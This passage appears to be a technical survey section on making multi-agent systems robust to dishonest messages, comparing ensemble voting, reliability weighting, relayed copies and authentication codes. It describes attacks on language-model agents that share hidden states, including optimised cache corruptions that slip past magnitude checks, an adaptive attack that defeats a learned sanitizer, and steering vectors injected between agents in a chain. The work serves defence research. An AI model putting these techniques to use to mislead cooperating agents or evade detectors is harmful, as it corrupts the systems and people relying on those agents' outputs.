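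### Combining actions instead of messages

Sun and colleagues call their method the ablated message ensemble. "Ablated" means that the receiver's network sees only some of the messages at a time:

1. During training, when every teammate is honest, the receiver picks k of its n messages at random at each step. Its network learns to choose an action from these k messages and the receiver's own observations.
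2. In use, the receiver runs this network once for every possible group of k messages, and each run proposes an action.
3. If the agent chooses from a list of actions, it takes the one with the most votes. If an action consists of numbers, such as a speed and a steering angle, it takes the median of each number over all the proposals.

With five messages and k = 2 there are 10 pairs. One dishonest sender appears in four of them, and the other six contain only honest senders. Because those six are a majority, the median of each action number stays within the range of the honest pairs' proposals, just as the median of a message entry stays within the honest range.

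Suppose the action is a speed, and the network averages the speeds in the two messages. The four honest teammates send 40, 42, 48 and 50, and the dishonest one sends 100. The honest pairs give speeds from 41 to 49, and the four pairs that include the dishonest message give 70 to 75. The median of the ten results is 47.5, compared with an average of 45 for the honest messages and 56 for all five. If the dishonest teammate sent 1,000 instead, the median would still be 47.5.

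This design avoids the dimension factor of long messages. A dishonest message of 64 numbers can make four of the ten proposals as extreme as the action allows, but it can't change the other six. Errors therefore add up over the coordinates of the action instead of those of the message. For an action of two numbers the factor is √2 ≈ 1.4, compared with 8 for a coordinate-wise median of messages of length 64. The coordinates of an action also tend to have a fixed meaning, such as acceleration to the north, so they are less arbitrary than those of a learned message.

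When the agent chooses from a list of actions, there are no coordinates to take a median over, so the groups of messages vote. Sun and colleagues prove that if the winning action gets more votes than there are groups containing a dishonest message, at least one honest group proposed it. With five messages, one of them dishonest, and groups of two (k = 2), the winning action needs at least five of the ten votes to meet this condition. If the six honest pairs split evenly between two actions, the four pairs containing the dishonest message can win by all voting for a third action.

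However, each proposal uses only part of the information. If honest messages are noisy reports of the same quantity, an average of two has a sampling error about 1.6 times that of an average of five. Pairing also spreads the effect of dishonest messages. When one of five messages is dishonest, 40% of the pairs include it. A larger k would use more information, but the guarantee for numerical actions requires more than half of the groups to contain only honest messages. With one dishonest message in five, k can't exceed 2, because only four of the ten groups of three are entirely honest. With two dishonest messages, k must be 1.

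The vote can also discard important information that only one honest teammate has. That teammate appears in only four of the ten pairs, so the other six can outvote those four. The same thing happens at every team size, because the guarantee against one dishonest sender requires the share of groups that leave out any given sender, (n − k)/n, to be above one half. Most groups therefore leave out any given honest teammate too. The coordinate-wise median has the same weakness, since it removes a warning that only one teammate sends.

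### Tests with eight or nine messages

Sun and colleagues tested the ensemble on three tasks, with k = 2 in each.

| Task | Agents | Messages received | Message length | Content of messages | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting food | 9 | 8 | 8 | fixed by the designers | a direction, or 2 numbers |
| Managing stock | 10 | 9 | 3 | fixed by the designers | 3 numbers |
| Classifying handwritten digits | 9 | 8 | 32 | learned | one of 4 moves, then a label |

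In the food task, a message gives the sender's position and its six sensor readings for the food the receiver is looking for. In the stock task, distributors tell one another how much of each of three products their customers requested. Only the digit task uses learned messages. Each agent sees a small patch of an image, moves around for five steps, and sends a vector that its network has learned to produce. In the undefended version, each receiver averages the eight vectors it gets.

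The strongest attack used a second network that learned to send the most damaging false messages. Sun and colleagues report scores only as plots, so the results here are comparisons. In the food and stock tasks, the ensemble's reward with one or two dishonest messages stayed close to its reward without an attack, as the guarantee predicts. With three, more than the guarantee covers, the ensemble still did better than an undefended team and a team trained against attackers. The team trained against attackers did no better than the undefended team, and both sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages.

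In the digit task, learned attacks badly misled the receivers that averaged messages, while the ensemble stayed accurate. Averaging worked moderately well with a few random messages. This fits the earlier geometry, since a message in a random direction usually has only a small component in the directions the receiver responds to. The attacker had to keep every entry between −3 and 3. If honest entries are close to zero, one attack message can therefore shift the average of eight messages by at most about 0.375 per entry, or about 2.1 in Euclidean distance for length 32.

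Two results suggest that the vote doesn't fully explain the ensemble's success. In the food task, Sun and colleagues tested a version that draws one random pair of messages at each step and follows its proposal. With two dishonest messages among eight, 13 of the 28 possible pairs include at least one, and this version has no vote to correct the error. Under attack, it did worse than the full ensemble but much better than the undefended team. In the digit task, the full ensemble also performed well when six of the eight messages were random, although only one of the 28 pairs was then free of false messages. A network that trains on two messages at a time may learn to rely more on its own observations, which would make any message less dangerous.

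The digit task shows that a learned attack can defeat the plain mean at d = 32. Sun and colleagues didn't compare the ensemble with a median of the messages, so the task doesn't show how well a coordinate-wise rule would have done.

For actions made of numbers, they also limit how much total reward an attack can cost, relative to what the same network earns from random honest groups. The loss is at most

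(R + γVP)/(1 − γ).

R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions within the range of the honest proposals. P is the largest difference between two such actions in the probabilities of the next state, summed over all states. V is the largest possible total reward, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of rewards at each later step. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, even P = 0.01 makes the limit about V, so it rules out almost nothing. The guarantee is informative only when the honest proposals all lead to nearly the same result.

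The receiver can also identify suspicious senders by comparing the actions it would take in response to each message. Sun and colleagues ran the network on one message at a time and measured how far each resulting action was from the median action. Over 20 episodes with two dishonest and six honest teammates, the dishonest ones stood out. Unlike spectral filtering, this test uses the receiver's own network to determine which differences between messages matter. However, an honest teammate with exclusive information would also suggest unusual actions.

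### Weighting each teammate's advice

Yu and colleagues developed a different defence, ADMAC (Active Defense Multi-Agent Communication), which weights each message by its estimated reliability. The receiver's network converts each message into a vector with one number per possible action, measuring how strongly the message supports that action. Another network, the reliability estimator, compares the message with the receiver's own observations and memory and gives it a weight between 0 and 1. The receiver adds the weighted vectors to its own preferences, and a softmax turns the totals into action probabilities.

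Suppose there are three actions and the receiver has no preference of its own. Three honest messages each add 1 to the first action, and a dishonest message adds 5 to the second. If every message has a weight of 1, the totals are 3, 5 and 0, and the receiver chooses the second action 88% of the time. If the estimator cuts the dishonest message's weight to 0.1, the totals are 3, 0.5 and 0, and the receiver chooses the first action 88% of the time.

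Like the ensemble, ADMAC combines vectors whose length is the number of actions, whatever the message length. But it adds them instead of taking a median or a vote, so its protection depends on the estimator. A dishonest message with a high weight can still dominate the sum, as in the example with equal weights.

Yu and colleagues trained the estimator on about 300,000 examples that included random and deliberately harmful messages. They labelled a message reliable if it favoured the action the receiver would most likely have chosen without an attack. The label does not depend on whether the sender is honest, so a false message can count as reliable and a true one as unreliable.

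Yu and colleagues compared ADMAC with the ensemble, attention-based communication without a defence, and training against attacks. All three tasks had teams of five, so each agent received four messages. Agents found food for one another in the first task, searched for a fixed prey in the second, and hunted for treasure in the third. They learned their messages in the last two. Yu and colleagues trained five versions of each method per task, ran 500 test episodes per setting, and plotted how many steps the team needed to finish.

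ADMAC did best overall. The ensemble resisted attacks to some extent, but it was slow even when no one attacked. Yu and colleagues attribute the slowness to the vote, which stops an agent from using information that only one teammate has. The treasure task depends entirely on such information. Each agent knows where its own treasure is but can't collect it, so the others have to find it from that agent's messages.

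The small teams made the comparison harder for the ensemble. With four messages, one of them dishonest, half of the six pairs contain the dishonest message, so the guarantee for numerical actions holds only for k = 1, where every proposal would rest on a single teammate's message. The attacks could also exceed what any majority rule can handle, because each message was independently false with some probability. Yu and colleagues set that probability to 30% in one set of tests, which makes at least two of the four messages false about 35% of the time. Sun and colleagues had more messages per receiver and assumed that fewer than half were false.

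ADMAC's advantage probably depends on how much the receiver can check for itself. For example, Yu and colleagues describe an agent that is told a target is at a place it has already searched. They acknowledge that reliability is hard to judge when messages are likely to carry unique information. They also found that a perfect estimator, which no real receiver could have, would have given better results than theirs. They didn't test a median or trimmed mean of the messages.

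### Checking relayed copies

Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, criticise what they call "blind trimmed-mean techniques". In their setting, each agent trains one model that predicts future reward and another that estimates the team's average reward, and repeatedly averages the parameters of both with its neighbours'. The agents therefore combine model parameters during training, not messages about what each agent sees.

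One of their objections is that each agent trims separately. If agent A holds the value 0 and agent B holds 2, and B averages the two while A discards B's value, A stays at 0 and B moves to 1. The team's average falls from 1 to 0.5, although neither agent sent a false value. This matters for agents that average repeatedly to reach agreement, but not for a receiver that combines messages once and acts on the result. The other objection, which applies to both settings, is that false values inside the accepted range still bias the result, as in the five-message examples.

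Lee and Panagou use relayed copies instead of trimming. Each agent sends its vector to its neighbours, who then pass on what they received. In a fully connected team of six, each vector reaches each teammate by five paths, one direct and one through each of the other four agents. If an attacker can alter at most two transmissions per step in the whole network, at least three of the five copies are unaltered. The receiver accepts a vector only if at least three copies match. Each agent must send 30 vectors per step instead of 5.

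Message length doesn't affect this check, because changing even one number out of 4,096 makes a copy differ from the others. Lee and Panagou prove that, when both models are linear, the agents' parameters converge to the same values as they would without an attack. Earlier methods guarantee only that the parameters end up near those values. But the proof assumes that every agent is honest and that attackers can tamper only with the links between them. A dishonest teammate could send the same false vector along every path, and all five copies would match.

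### Language models that share hidden states

In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) studied teams of language-model agents in which specialists each held part of the evidence for a question. There were about four specialists per question on average, close to the number of senders in the five-message examples.

Each specialist sent a coordinator agent a short text and its key-value cache, the vectors that a language model stores for each token and refers back to. The caches totaled about 279 megabytes per question, or about 36 million numbers per specialist at two bytes per number. The coordinator answered the question from the caches. On 65 questions from the HiddenBench benchmark, the small open model Qwen3-4B answered 22 correctly this way, compared with 15 when the specialists sent only text. That difference could be due to chance.

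Brito and Baquero then corrupted one specialist per question, changing only the part of the cache that came from its hidden reasoning steps. To detect the corruption, the coordinator compared the magnitude of each specialist's vectors with the median magnitude of the other specialists' vectors. It rejected at most one specialist, and only if the ratio was above 1.25. The table gives the number of correct answers before any rejection. Without an attack, the team got 21 correct in this set of runs.

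| Change to one specialist's hidden state | Exact match | Correct answers out of 65 | Corrupted specialists caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.323 | 21 | |
| Random replacement | 0.000 | 0 | 65 |
| Multiplied by eight | 0.000 | 0 | 65 |
| Random direction, ordinary magnitude | 0.354 | 23 | 0 |
| State borrowed from another question, ordinary magnitude | 0.338 | 22 | 0 |
| Optimised direction, ordinary magnitude | 0.077 | 5 | 0 |

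The check caught every corrupted state in the two crude attacks and rejected none of the 253 honest states in the clean runs. Dropping the corrupted specialist brought the score back to 22 and 25 correct answers. But the check missed all the corrupted states of ordinary magnitude. Of these, only the one whose direction Brito and Baquero had optimised did harm. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a dishonest message at an ordinary distance does harm through its direction. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, another benchmark, the optimised attack cut the number of correct answers from 47 to 16, and the check missed it again.

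The optimised attack requires the coordinator's weights, the correct answer and a separate optimisation for every question. When Brito and Baquero reused a change optimised for a neighbouring question, the coordinator still got 16 of 65 right, which is not clearly different from the unattacked score. A single change applied to every question did no damage. These results come from one small model, and an attacker with a better method might do more harm without the weights.

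Brito and Baquero also trained a detector, a "learned sanitizer", to pick out the corrupted specialist. Against an attack that took the detector into account, it rejected none of the 65 corrupted specialists. The coordinator got 6 answers right, compared with 7 when it dropped specialists at random at the same rate. A difference of one question isn't evidence that the detector did harm, but it shows no benefit either. If the coordinator knew which specialist to drop, it would get 22 right, so nearly all of the loss came from failing to identify the corrupted state.

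They didn't test a median, trimmed mean, Krum or any other robust way to combine the hidden states. The only median in the experiments is in the magnitude check, which reduces each specialist's state to a single number. They cite the robust rules from distributed training but point out that an honest specialist can be an outlier because it saw evidence that the others didn't. In a related test, 10 of 21 correct answers had at least one specialist whose removal made the answer wrong.

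A coordinate-wise median of whole caches would also be hard to define. Specialists that read texts of different lengths produce caches of different lengths, so an entry in one may have no counterpart in another. A designer could take the median over only the parts that line up, such as the hidden reasoning steps if every specialist takes the same number of them, but the earlier problems of arbitrary axes and unusual honest senders would remain.

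Brito and Baquero recommend protecting the channel instead. The sender attaches a code, computed from the cache with a secret key, and the coordinator rejects any cache that doesn't match its code. In replays of their recorded runs, this check accepted all 774 honest states and rejected all 295 altered ones. Like relayed copies, it catches tampering after the message leaves the sender, but not a dishonest specialist that computes a valid code for its own false state.

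In some designs each receiver gets only one message, so a median, a subset search or a vote can't help if that message is false. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, tested one such design, a chain of four language-model agents that plan, criticise, refine and judge an answer. Each agent passes its cache to the next.

Wang and colleagues ran the chain with and without a malicious text instruction and recorded how the hidden states differed. They then added a vector based on this difference to the caches in a run without the malicious text. In their strongest version, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 87% to between 3% and 20%, depending on which handoff they changed. These figures come from a search over many settings, so they show what a well-informed attacker could achieve, not the typical effect. Control tests with random directions indicated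 that the drop wasn't just due to disturbing the hidden states.

### Similar problems in driving and graph networks

Cooperating vehicles can share the features that their neural networks extract from sensor data, and these vectors can be very long. According to Sun and colleagues, Tu and colleagues studied attacks on these messages and trained the receiving networks to withstand them. Sun and colleagues object that this work considers only small changes to a message. But small changes to each entry can add up in a long vector. If an attacker may change each of 100,000 entries by 0.01, the whole vector can move a Euclidean distance of about 3.2.

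Graph neural networks combine vectors in a similar way. Each node, such as a person in a social network, combines the learned vectors of its neighbours, and many nodes have only a few neighbours. A designer can replace the usual average with a median, a trimmed mean or a soft medoid, which is a weighted average that favours vectors close to the others. An attacker that can only add links to the graph can make a node include the vectors of other existing nodes, but it can't set those vectors to arbitrary numbers because the network computes them. A rule that resists false links may therefore still fail against a teammate that chooses all 64 numbers of its message.
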